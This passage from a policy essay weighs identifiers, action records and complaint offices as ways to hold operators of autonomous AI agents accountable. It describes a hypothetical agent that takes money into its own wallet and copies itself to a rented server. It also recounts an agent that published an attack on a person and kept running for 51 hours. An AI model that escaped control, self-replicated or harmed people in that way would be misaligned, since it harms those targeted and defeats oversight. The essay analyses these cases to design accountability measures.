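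An agent might even have no owner. Lopez imagines one called Lucy that moves money into a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. California knew whom to sue when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, but it wouldn't know whom to sue over Lucy. Lopez accepts that nobody has documented such a system, but the idea isn't far-fetched. Blycha and colleagues cite October research from Anthropic that found AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

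This objection shows that identifiers wouldn't catch everyone, but it is a much weaker reason to do nothing. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those companies know which account pays for each request. If all three issued an identifier with every account that runs agents, most commercial agents would have one without a new government registry. Criminals and some hobbyists would move to downloaded models, but the letting agency and Anna's start-up, the sort of operators behind ordinary mistakes, probably wouldn't bother. The fund would cover the remaining cases.

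### MJ Rathbun again

The agent MJ Rathbun kept working for 51 hours after it published an attack on Shambaugh, and its operator came forward after six days. If the agent's profile had included an identifier, Shambaugh could have written to the operator that first evening instead of appealing to strangers on his blog. If the operator had read the message within two hours and switched the agent off, it would have stopped 49 hours sooner.

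A contact address might not have helped, though. This operator had told the agent to answer comments itself, and might well have let it answer complaints too. A rule could require a human to answer complaints, but compliance would be hard to check. And if the operator had ordered the attack, which Shambaugh thought 20% likely, the operator would only have learned from the complaint that the attack had worked. The identifier would still have helped, because whoever issued it could have given a court the operator's name.

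An action record might have settled who was to blame. It could have shown whether the operator sent an instruction before the post went up, and when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the agent's personality file. Shambaugh's own access to the record would not have covered these details, so he would have needed someone with wider access to check them. The agent also ran on a machine the operator controlled and used models from several companies, so only the operator, whom the record might incriminate, would have had all of it. The model companies' partial records could still have exposed a crude forgery.

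The intake office would have mattered more to a volunteer without Shambaugh's audience than to Shambaugh, who got his answer through his blog. It would also have needed an urgent track, since he waited only six days and British financial firms, for example, have eight weeks to respond. If the post counted as opinion, the office might not have been able to order its removal. He could have expected an answer and perhaps a correction, but copies of the post and search results would have remained.

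All of this assumes that a hobbyist would have registered. GitHub's terms already require a human to accept responsibility for each automated account and supply a valid email address. A button that forwarded complaints to that address would have given Shambaugh much of what the identifier offers even if the hobbyist had not registered, and GitHub could add one without a new law.
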